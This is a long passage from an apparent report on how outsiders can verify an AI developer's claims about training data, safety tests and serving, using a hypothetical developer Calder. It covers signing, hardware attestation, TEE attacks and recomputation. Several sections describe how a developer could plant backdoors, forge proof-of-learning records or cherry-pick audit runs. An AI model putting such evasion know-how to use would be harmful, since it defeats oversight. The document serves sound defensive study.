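Companies have made the most progress on signing finished models. Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer developed a common method through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the written standard in June. According to OpenSSF, the standard handles models of any format and size, and the signer can use an ordinary key pair,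 a self-signed certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore is a service that ties signatures to an online identity and records them in a public log called Rekor. The person checking a model enters the identity that should have signed it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The status of model signing on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is less clear. OpenSSF writes that it has integrated signing there, while HiddenLayer describes Google as "prototyping" it. A signature protects only downloaders who check it.

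Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry guide to model signing from March, sets out maturity levels for companies that want to adopt the practice. A model signature would show Heron that the file came from Calder, but not how Calder made it.

Two tools from ordinary software cover the earlier links. One is in-toto, a format for signed statements about each step of a production process. The owner of the process writes down in advance who may carry out which step and in what order, and a checker can confirm that the statements fit the plan. The other is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how well a company protects its build records. Build level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. At level 2, a hosted build service must produce and sign the record. At level 3, the service must also prevent the people whose code it builds from forging the record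 or reaching the signing key.

If Calder trained Heron at something like level 3, its engineers could not write the training record by hand. That would help Calder's security team much more than a regulator who distrusts Calder, since Calder would presumably run the service. SLSA is also an awkward fit for AI. Spoczynski and colleagues found that it was starting to see some use for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but Tan and colleagues object that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where data came from and how a model changed over time.

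Bills of materials fill part of that gap. In manufacturing, a bill of materials is a list of a product's parts, and software companies use similar lists to find which products contain a faulty library. The two main software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that can list datasets and models as well as code. Maruseac (2025), an engineer on Google's open-source security team, wants to combine these lists with model signatures and SLSA records in a searchable database. Even if no outsider ever saw the database, Calder could use it to find which of its models had been trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned.

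But an AI bill of materials is harder to check than a software one. A sceptic can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the distributed copy. Aguirre and Millet point out that training twice on the same data with the same code can produce different weights, and that repeating a large run costs too much anyway. They conclude that a trusted system or third party has to certify each step as it happens.

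### Two attempts to join the pieces

Atlas is an attempt at such a system. Its software attaches to the training pipeline, hashes the pipeline's inputs and outputs, and sends signed records to a modified version of Rekor. The pipeline runs in a protected environment, so the records are signed with a hardware-generated key.

Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing manifests. Storing earlier results for reuse and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. There isn't much reason to expect the same overhead in pretraining Heron, where 8% would turn 50 days into 54. The tests were preliminary and involved fine-tuning BERT, a language model from 2018, and a search-ranking model with versions built on models of about 2 billion weights. Atlas also had only limited means of attesting what ran on graphics processors,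 which do most of the computation in training a large model.

Atlas assumes that the log's operator and the verifiers are honest, that the hardware works correctly and that everyone manages their keys well, but it doesn't assume that developers are honest. The paper's claim that the log can expose undeclared inputs and deliberate omissions seems too strong, because Atlas records only what passes through the pipelines it's attached to. A developer who wants to hide a dataset can prepare it and train on it somewhere else.

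Tan and colleagues propose keeping models that lack signed records out of a company's trusted systems. Their "promotion gate" checks the signed claims about a model, which would be written as in-toto statements and a CycloneDX bill of materials, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial run in a sealed environment then shows the file trying to contact the internet, the gate blocks it.

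Calder could use the same gate for its own releases and hold Heron back until every training claim has a valid signature. Nobody knows yet how well this would work, because Tan and colleagues have published a plan for testing the gate but no results. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so judging the gate will depend heavily on their other planned measurements, which include delays and false alarms on harmless models.

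### A signed statement can be false

All these tools depend on statements written by Calder or by software it controls. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that it hasn't changed, but not that it was true.

If Calder labels a batch of pirated novels as forum posts, every hash still matches and every signature is valid. But the records help later, because the manifest contains the hashes of the novels. If a court orders Calder to open the files, Calder can't substitute real forum posts. It also can't deny having signed the label.

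It would be worse if Calder trained Heron on the novels and left them out of the manifest. A checker could then open every listed file and not find the novels. Aguirre and Millet describe this possibility, in which a provider presents a partial training set and nobody can tell. To catch the omission, the checker would need evidence that doesn't come from Calder, perhaps from the hardware or from rerunning some of the training.

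### What the law asks for instead

California and the European Union both require developers to describe their training data, but these descriptions don't work like commitments. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, explains that California's law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired it, and whether it contains copyrighted or private material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". OpenAI's disclosure under California's law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included.

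A summary like this is easy to read, but hardly anyone can test it because almost any training set would fit. The root of a Merkle tree can be tested because it fits only one training set, though it is meaningless to a reader.

A law could require both a data summary and a root. Suppose Calder publishes a summary stating that its data contains no pirated books, along with the root for its billion documents, and a regulator can demand any 300 documents it chooses. If 1% of the collection were pirated, the sample would include at least one pirated document 95% of the time, and the proofs for all 300 would total 288 kilobytes. The sample would almost certainly miss a few hundred poisoned documents among a billion, and it would not cover data outside the tree. Still, the requirement would replace a vague statement with one that the regulator could show to be false.

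A commitment might also ease one of the industry's objections. xAI sued over the California law, arguing among other things that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court denied the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing. A root hash reveals no trade secrets, but a company might still object to the inspections that make it useful.

Orr also argues that even a full list of contents would not explain why a developer chose them, or how its web crawler decided which pages to collect. Commitments don't explain this either. A signed copy of the filtering code would show which rules Calder applied, but not the reasons for them, which are in meetings and messages that no manifest covers.

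### When a signature scheme weakens

Copyright suits and international agreements can last for decades, and a signature may not stay trustworthy that long. If someone finds a way to work out Calder's secret signing key from its public one, they could sign false statements in Calder's name. Calder could then also disown an embarrassing statement it really made by calling it a forgery.

This became a practical worry on 2 December 2026, when three US government cybersecurity bodies announced in *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin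 (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software, but didn't say that anyone had broken them.

Outside experts have tried to infer what the agencies did not say. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the list of methods that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about P-256, one of those curves, partly because Chrome is about to stop trusting it for certain certificates. He adds that he has no idea what an attack would cost. Both conclusions are inferences from careful readings of what the agencies and browser makers published.

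On 3 December, the standards agency NIST (2026) advised organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, and said it remained confident in its own post-quantum standards, which include the signature scheme ML-DSA. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the statement names no affected algorithms, and notes that NIST promises a faster timetable. The existing timetable was already fairly tight. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in October, deprecates both elliptic curves and the older RSA method after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

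If Calder's signature scheme failed, its old records would still have some value. The methods that the NSA singled out are for signatures and for exchanging keys, and none of them is a hash function, so the links between Heron's data, checkpoints and weights would hold. Calder would lose the proof of who vouched for them, and when.

The log can preserve that proof. While the old scheme is still safe, the log's operator signs the current root with a new scheme, and several independent parties store copies. Years later, a checker can verify the new signature, follow the Merkle proof from the root to Calder's statement, and conclude that the statement existed before forgery was possible. One new signature protects every entry in the log. It is hard to choose when to sign with the new scheme, because whoever finds an attack on the old one may keep it secret.

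Calder also has to change which keys checkers accept for new statements. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable "anchors" (keys that checkers trust as a starting point) remain. If Calder adds an ML-DSA key but checkers still accept new statements under its P-256 key, a forger will use the P-256 key.

New signature schemes can fail too. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to recover keys good enough to forge signatures in a small test version of HAWK, a scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. No deployed system used HAWK. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that a later theoretical attack from Anthropic does not break ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to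 improve. It encourages combining two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that a forger would have to break both. It also recommends building systems in which operators can replace a scheme quickly, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility.

Replacing a scheme is mostly a software update for Calder's servers and the log, but harder for keys inside chips. Garrett writes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and a 2,048-bit version of RSA, which the NSA now tolerates only for compatibility with old systems. If chips like these signed Heron's training records, Calder might have to replace the hardware before it could sign new records safely.

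## How can hardware show which program ran?

Calder holds the key that signs its records, so it can sign false ones. With attestation, the signing key is inside a processor, supposedly out of the owner's reach. If this works, Calder can't sign a false record of what ran on the server, even though it owns the server.

### From the factory to the certificate

Suppose a law firm wants to send a confidential contract to Heron, and first wants to know which program will receive it.

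The process begins at the factory, where the chip's maker (usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA) gives each processor a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

When Calder's server starts, it measures its software, meaning it hashes each component before running it. It combines the hashes in a special register. If R is the register's current value and c is the next component, the new value is H(R, H(c)), where H is the hash function. The server measures the firmware first, then the operating system, then the program that serves Heron. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If Calder adds a program that copies customers' prompts, the value changes at that step, and nothing loaded afterwards can change it back.

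The protected environment then creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a statement containing the register's final value, the environment's new public key and a random number that the law firm has just sent. The random number stops Calder from reusing an old statement from when the server was running the right program.

The law firm's software checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the register's value with the fingerprint that Calder has published for its serving code. Some products leave part of this work to a separate service. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, for example, describes a product that has an Intel service examine the evidence. If both checks pass, the software encrypts the contract with the environment's public key, so only the environment can decrypt it.

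The law firm no longer has to trust Calder's staff, but it does have to trust the chip maker to keep the keys secret and to build chips that measure correctly. A dishonest maker could issue a certificate for a "chip" that is really a program, and the law firm would have no way to tell.

It also relies on the published code. A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but someone still has to read that program and confirm that it doesn't copy prompts. If Calder publishes the source code, the reader must also be able to turn it into exactly the same file that is on the server, or the fingerprint could belong to a different program. Few companies make this possible. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source system for private AI services, found that Google and Anthropic had published neither source code nor finished programs for their own systems, and that Apple had published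 enough for outsiders to inspect its software but not to rebuild it.

Finally, the law firm relies on the guards at the data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the May workshop on verification, notes that the hardware's protections typically do little against a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the machine.

The register covers the software that the server loaded, but not necessarily the files that the software opens later, such as Heron's weights. For an attestation to support a claim about training or serving, the measured program has to hash the data or weights itself and include the hash in what the hardware signs.

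### Attested training

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated this for training in 2024. Their system, AICert, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. According to Aguirre and Millet, the TPM first measures the machine's firmware and system files as it starts. AICert then takes the training code, settings and data, runs the training, and has the TPM sign a certificate that binds these inputs to the resulting weights.

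A chain of such certificates could catch the omission that ordinary signed records miss. Suppose Calder trains Heron on pirated novels and leaves them out of its manifest. If hardware certifies every step from the first random weights to the finished model, each step has to begin with exactly the weights that the previous step produced. Calder can't add the novels between two steps, because the weights would change and so would their hash. It can't add them during a step either, because the measured program hashes everything it reads. The chain supports the words "and nothing else" in the data claim, which a manifest alone can't do. But the chain has to be unbroken, because if only 99 of Heron's 100 checkpoints have certificates, Calder can train on the novels just before the uncertified one. The chain also covers only Heron, not a second model in another building.

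AICert is a long way from this. It works only for fine-tuning, on machines rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with data already public online. Aguirre and Millet note that no third party had audited it and that nobody had tested its robustness. It also uses a virtual TPM, a software version that Microsoft provides, so the checker has to trust Microsoft as well.

They also claim too much when they write that a verifier could confirm that training introduced no copyrighted material or backdoors. The certificate identifies the data, but someone still has to search it for copyrighted or poisoned documents. They acknowledge in their list of limitations that the project doesn't yet address detecting poisoned models and datasets.

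EQTY Lab, an American company, sells something similar called Verifiable Compute, which it announced with Intel and NVIDIA in December 2024. The company describes it as a hardware-based "notary" that issues certificates for AI work. Hedera's *New Verifiable Compute Solution from EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Anchors Trust* (2024) adds that the product meets level 3 of SLSA, the grading scheme for build records, and anchors its certificates on Hedera's public ledger. That would make it hard for Calder to withdraw a certificate later.

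In July 2025, EQTY Lab (2025) reported that Verifiable Compute also ran on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, and claimed speed gains of more than 400,000 times over "conventional methods". The comparison is probably with purely cryptographic proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that zero-knowledge proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, so almost anything done in hardware is fast by comparison. The 400,000 figure doesn't show how much slower Verifiable Compute is than ordinary training, which a company would want to know before deciding whether to use it.

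### Many chips at once

Calder pretrained Heron on 1,000 linked processors, which are much harder to protect than a single chip. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main protected environments for ordinary processors, encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine. MIRI points out that this made the technology much easier to adopt, because developers no longer have to write special software for it. But the graphics processors (GPUs) that train models are separate chips that constantly exchange data.

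NVIDIA first offered a protected mode in the H100, a GPU from its Hopper generation. The H100 encrypts data sent between the main processor and the GPU. Several Hopper GPUs in one server can work together in a protected mode, but the data they send directly to one another is not encrypted. Blackwell chips can encrypt those links too, and in January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its next system, Vera Rubin, would extend the protection to all 72 GPUs in a rack. A training run on Heron's scale would still have to connect many racks.

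For answering questions on a single GPU, the slowdown is small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model and almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. (Some of them worked at Phala, which sells this kind of service.)

Training on several GPUs gave a very different result. When GPUs train a model together, each works on different text, and they have to combine their results after every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training slows when every one of those exchanges has to be encrypted and checked. With only four GPUs, a training step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. At the average slowdown, Heron's 50 days of pretraining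 would become 400. Chips that encrypt the links in hardware should do far better, and NVIDIA says that Blackwell runs at nearly full speed in protected mode. But in May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still judged current systems typically impractical for large-scale training, or for serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Heron's weights take up only 60 gigabytes, so Calder could serve Heron from a protected environment today. Proving how Calder trained Heron would be much more expensive.

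### Private services at Apple and Google

The companies that use attestation at scale do so mainly to keep their own staff from seeing customers' requests. Methods that don't rely on hardware can also do this, but they are slow. *OpenPcc* cites THOR, a system that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it and produces about one token every five seconds.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log that allows no deletions. An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days, along with tools for examining it and a version that researchers can run on a Mac, and it pays for important discoveries.

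So if Apple put a program that stores users' requests on these servers, it would either have to publish that program, where a researcher might find it, or leave it out of the log, in which case iPhones would refuse to connect. Few companies give outsiders that much information. But Apple made the chips, issued the certificates and ran the servers, and *OpenPcc* objects that users have to trust the company that the system is meant to guard against. As precautions, Apple photographed server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, fitted a tamper switch, and had an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival, but an outsider can't repeat these checks.

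In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which changes the objection. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a single dishonest maker shouldn't be able to fake it. Apple also keeps a permanent, checkable list of all the hardware in the Google part of the service. The companies say they wrote the software underneath the protected environments as open source, and *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) presents this as a way for outsiders to inspect it. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

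Google's own service, Private AI Compute, gives outsiders less to examine than the system Google helped build for Apple. It runs on AMD processors and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Outsiders can't read its code, and *OpenPcc* notes that Google both operates the service and vouches for the hardware. Google hired a security firm, NCC Group, to review the system. Outsiders can rely on NCC Group's judgment but can't repeat its review.

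None of this automatically shows which model is answering. Apple promises to publish its code and protects its model files against tampering, but a privacy guarantee would still hold if Apple replaced its model with a worse one. To verify Calder's serving claim, a customer would need the attestation and the test report to contain the same hash of Heron's weights.

### Private services at Anthropic and OpenAI

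Anthropic has published a design but no product. The design, described in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), is meant to protect the model's weights from thieves and users' data from staff. The paper also suggests that developers of dangerous models might keep the weights sealed from the start of pretraining, so that even the developers could never handle them directly.

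Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explains how the company might show which program ran when the AI chips lack a protected mode. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected part of the system, so engineers can change it freely. Only a small program inside the protected part, called the loader, can decrypt prompts and weights and send them to the AI chip. Before the loader gets the decryption keys, a separate machine called a keyserver checks a TPM attestation to confirm that the right loader is running. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them.

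This is a sensible defence against a thief or a rogue employee. It gives less protection to a customer who distrusts Anthropic, because Anthropic reviews the code, signs it and, by default, runs the keyserver that determines what is trusted. The company also says it would, for now, rely on its cloud providers for the physical security of the servers and the software that separates virtual machines.

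Anthropic says it is exploring keyservers run by other parties, which could matter a great deal for verification. If a regulator ran one for Heron, the weights would decrypt only for code it had approved. Calder would then need the regulator's agreement to remove a safety filter, at least on servers that rely on that keyserver. The obvious risk is that Heron would go offline if the keyserver failed. The arrangement also requires that Calder can't keep a decrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, which is hard to ensure once the weights exist.

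On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the system processes prompts in attested environments whose security others can verify independently. OpenAI hasn't given a date for general release. For now, most outsiders can check very little, and even customers in the trial will need to know what the attested code does before they can learn much from the attestation.

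Private services may also make it harder for a company to notice someone misusing the model over many conversations, because the company can't read its customers' requests. OpenAI's answer is a companion system called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer keeps the text or holds the keys to it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that attestation and similar tools can improve privacy and safety together.

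Anthropic raises the possibility of a loader that would not run the model without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests. If Calder built such a loader and attested it, a regulator could confirm, without reading any requests, that every request through that server had passed the filter. Ordinary tests show only that the filter was on when somebody tested it.

### Running the safety test inside

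In the Heron example, the test claim could be false because Calder tested an earlier checkpoint. An attestable audit prevents this by running the test inside a protected environment.

Calder puts Heron's encrypted weights into the environment, and an evaluator puts in its 1,000 dangerous requests, also encrypted. Before handing over its keys, each side checks the attestation to make sure the program inside won't leak its files. The program hashes the weights, the requests and the scoring code, runs the test, and produces a signed record that this model refused 990 of the 1,000 requests in this test. The evaluator never sees the weights, and because Calder never sees the requests, it can't train Heron on them before the next test.

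Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed this method in *Attestable Audits* and built a prototype that ran typical audit tests on Llama 3.1, one of Meta's published models. At the workshop in May, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, presented ways to run such confidential audits, including ones with classified questions. A government might be willing to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons this way, even if it would never send its questions to a company.

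The result is particularly useful if Calder also attests its public servers. A customer can then compare the hash of the weights in the audit with the hash from the server. If they match, the model answering the customer is the one the evaluator tested. The comparison should also include filters and standing instructions.

Calder could still cheat by choosing which results to publish. If it could run the audit on 20 versions of Heron, or run the same test 20 times with slightly different instructions, it could publish only the best score, which would still have a valid signature. The evaluator therefore has to control how often the test runs, or the environment has to number every run and include the number in the result. Calder might also learn the questions if the protected environment can be broken, as researchers have shown some can.

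### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on leading protected environments. Together, they affected products from Intel and AMD. All three required access to the server itself, but Battering RAM needed only about $50 worth of equipment, and the others less than $1,000.

TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, is the most serious of these attacks for verification. It worked on recent servers with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and the team extracted secret attestation keys from Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that a program is running in a protected environment. The team showed that the attack could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, because the GPU's protection depends on the processor beside it.

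Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks of this kind, and that customers should use physical security as well. This is a reasonable answer for a law firm that rents protected servers from a large cloud company such as Google, which has guards and cameras and little to gain from helping Calder cheat.

It is a poor answer when Calder owns the building, because the guards work for Calder and a suspicious regulator or rival is worried about the people who can open the server cabinets. One extracted key might also be enough to sign false statements about any number of machines until the maker found out and cancelled it. Apple's list of approved hardware may help, since a key from a server that isn't on the list should be useless against Apple's service. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that record tampering, but concludes that attestations from inside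 a hostile state's data centre probably wouldn't be enough by themselves.

### Failures at private-inference companies

The failures that companies reported in November 2026 didn't require anyone to open a server. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reviews Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three smaller companies that sell private access to AI models.

A security researcher, HD Moore, planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. After he published his results, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' models, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and stopped on 11 November. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks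 the protected environment would have stopped the breach if Phala had used it properly.

At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but the software inside it had a flaw that an attacker used between 6 and 8 November to run malicious code within the protected environment. An attestation wouldn't have warned customers, because the server was running the program that NEAR AI had published. Outside reviewers had been reading that program for months. A company called teemoon pointed out part of the weakness in August but missed the two mistakes that made the attack possible.

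Venice advertised end-to-end encryption for a service built on the same kind of hardware. On 25 November a researcher known as KTibow described a weakness that could let an insider at Venice read the answers. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the weakness, and Miller wrote one of those reviews.

Phala and NEAR AI published accounts of their incidents, which many companies wouldn't do, and volunteers could look for flaws only because the code was open. But publishing code doesn't mean that anyone competent has checked it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services share, from 2025, and knows of none of the companies paying people to find flaws in their private inference.

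## Can a checker rerun part of the work and compare results?

In recomputation, the checker reruns part of the work on its own machines and compares the results with Calder's. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require the checker to trust the chip maker, the guards at the data centre or whoever reviewed the code. But Calder has to trust the checker, because the checker must see the data and weights for whatever part it reruns.

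### Rerunning part of Heron's training

Calder divides pretraining into segments and commits to the weights at the start and end of each. It also commits to the order of Heron's training documents and to the random seeds, the numbers that determine every "random" choice a program makes. After Calder has made these commitments, the checker picks some segments at random. For each one, Calder hands over the starting weights and the data. The checker confirms that they match the commitments, trains through the segment, and compares the resulting weights with the ones Calder recorded.

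Suppose Calder secretly mixed pirated novels into half a day of training. The records for that half-day list only the declared documents, but the weights at the end of it also reflect the novels, so a checker who reruns it with the declared documents will get different weights. Reruns of the other segments will match Calder's records, because each starts from the weights that Calder really had at that point. To detect the novels, the checker therefore has to rerun a segment that included them.

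If Calder altered a share f of the segments, k random checks will all miss the alterations with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one altered segment is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 1% of segments altered and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

Checking takes much less computation when the segments are short. The novels take up half a day, or 1%, of Heron's 50 days of pretraining. If Calder commits only to its 100 checkpoints, a single segment contains the novels, and the checker would have to rerun 95 of the 100 segments for a 95% chance of including it. If Calder divides the run into 10,000 segments of about seven minutes, 100 of them contain novels, and rerunning 300 segments gives the same chance of including at least one of those. This repeats 3% of pretraining and takes a day and a half on 1,000 processors.

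But if Calder altered only one segment in 10,000, the same 300 checks would find it 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the checker would have to rerun 9,500 segments, which is almost all of pretraining.

A saboteur may need to tamper with only one segment of Heron's training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, and each seven-minute segment contains 600 million tokens. Random reruns are therefore good evidence of how much computing Calder used and roughly which data it trained on, but poor evidence that nobody made a small, deliberate change.

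Calder also has to keep the weights for any segment the checker might pick. At 60 gigabytes a copy, 10,000 copies take 600 terabytes, and a rerun also needs the training program's working state, which can be twice the size of the weights. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific training runs, saves most of this space by committing in stages. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes one Merkle root for all that pass's checkpoints, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking.

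### Why honest reruns differ

So far, this assumes that an honest rerun ends with exactly the recorded weights. On ordinary hardware it usually doesn't, because computers round numbers.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Near 10^8, representable numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10^8 changes nothing. The order of addition can therefore change the answer, because (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0 while 1 + (10^8 − 10^8) gives 1.

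A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units and combines their partial sums. Another model of chip splits the sum differently, so it rounds differently. Training consists largely of such sums, and each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow. Some chips also multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on chips from different makers.

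Most training software has a "deterministic" setting, but Donaghy and colleagues explain that it only makes results repeatable on the same machine. Two kinds of chip can still produce different results from each other, even if each produces the same result every time.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which started this line of research, measured how much these differences matter for two image-recognition models, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. It expressed each rerun's error as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently. For ResNet-20, rerunning one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1%. Rerunning all 78,000 steps in one go, with the same starting weights and data order, gave an error of about 95%, so the copy was almost as different from the original as an independently trained model. Deterministic settings reduced this error to 57% for ResNet-20 and made no real difference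 for ResNet-50.

So a checker can't verify Heron by retraining it from the beginning and comparing the final weights. It has to start each segment from Calder's recorded weights, so that errors don't build up, and even then it has to allow for some difference between its results and Calder's.

### How a tolerance helps a cheat

In proof-of-learning, the checker accepts a segment if rerunning it produces weights within a set distance of the recorded ones. The distance has to be larger than the usual rounding noise, or the checker will accuse honest developers. To save work, the checker reruns only the segments in which the weights changed most, because a forged record was expected to contain sudden jumps.

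Suppose honest reruns of Heron's segments differ from the original results by up to 1 unit, and the checker allows 1.5. Calder could shift the weights by half a unit in the same chosen direction in every segment and still pass every check. Over 10,000 segments, these shifts could add up to 5,000 units, whereas rounding errors partly cancel out because they point in different directions.

Researchers soon showed that people could forge these records. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that an earlier published attack worked only with settings that a careful checker would avoid, but their own forgeries passed under many settings and took much less computation to produce. A forger could also exploit the rule about large changes to steer the checker towards harmless segments, which is a good reason to choose segments at random.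 The team, which included all seven people who had proposed proof-of-learning, concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a scheme called proof-of-training-data that makes forgery harder. The developer has to compute the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed then determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single comma in the data produces a completely different order, so a forger can't easily work backwards from a finished model to a false dataset that appears to explain it.

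They also found a test that needs no retraining. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. A checker can therefore take a few documents from a segment and measure how well each checkpoint predicts them. The score should jump at the checkpoint right after that segment. If it doesn't, Calder probably didn't train on those documents when it said it did.

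Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computing as the training. The method detected invented checkpoints, records that joined two separate runs, and segments in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

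The scheme is much weaker against hidden additions. A checker can't test whether Heron has memorized the pirated novels without knowing which novels to try. When the team secretly added data to one segment, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and rerunning that segment confirmed the cheating. But the smallest addition they tried was 5%, and they acknowledge that the scheme would miss a backdoor or a modest addition to a few segments. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training, so nobody can commit to it in advance. Part of Heron's last two weeks of training would probably fall outside the scheme.

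### Getting exactly the same numbers

If an honest rerun reproduced every bit, the checker would not need to allow for small differences. It could hash its own result, compare the hash with Calder's, and treat any mismatch as a fault.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made results match across different chips by recording how numbers were rounded. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips. Results can still differ when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

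With this log, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical models when training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and when fine-tuning a small GPT-2 (117 million weights). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 2 terabytes. The auditor used only about 20 of the logged choices in each step. A dishonest developer could falsify some of those choices, but could then only choose among slightly different versions of an honestly trained model. Srivastava and colleagues still list the effects of such manipulation as a question for future work.

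The method in *Verde*, by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Gensyn, doesn't need the log. Gensyn wants customers to be able to rent computing power from strangers. The team's software library, RepOps, performs additions in the same order on every chip wherever the order affects the rounding. Different parts of a calculation can still run at the same time.

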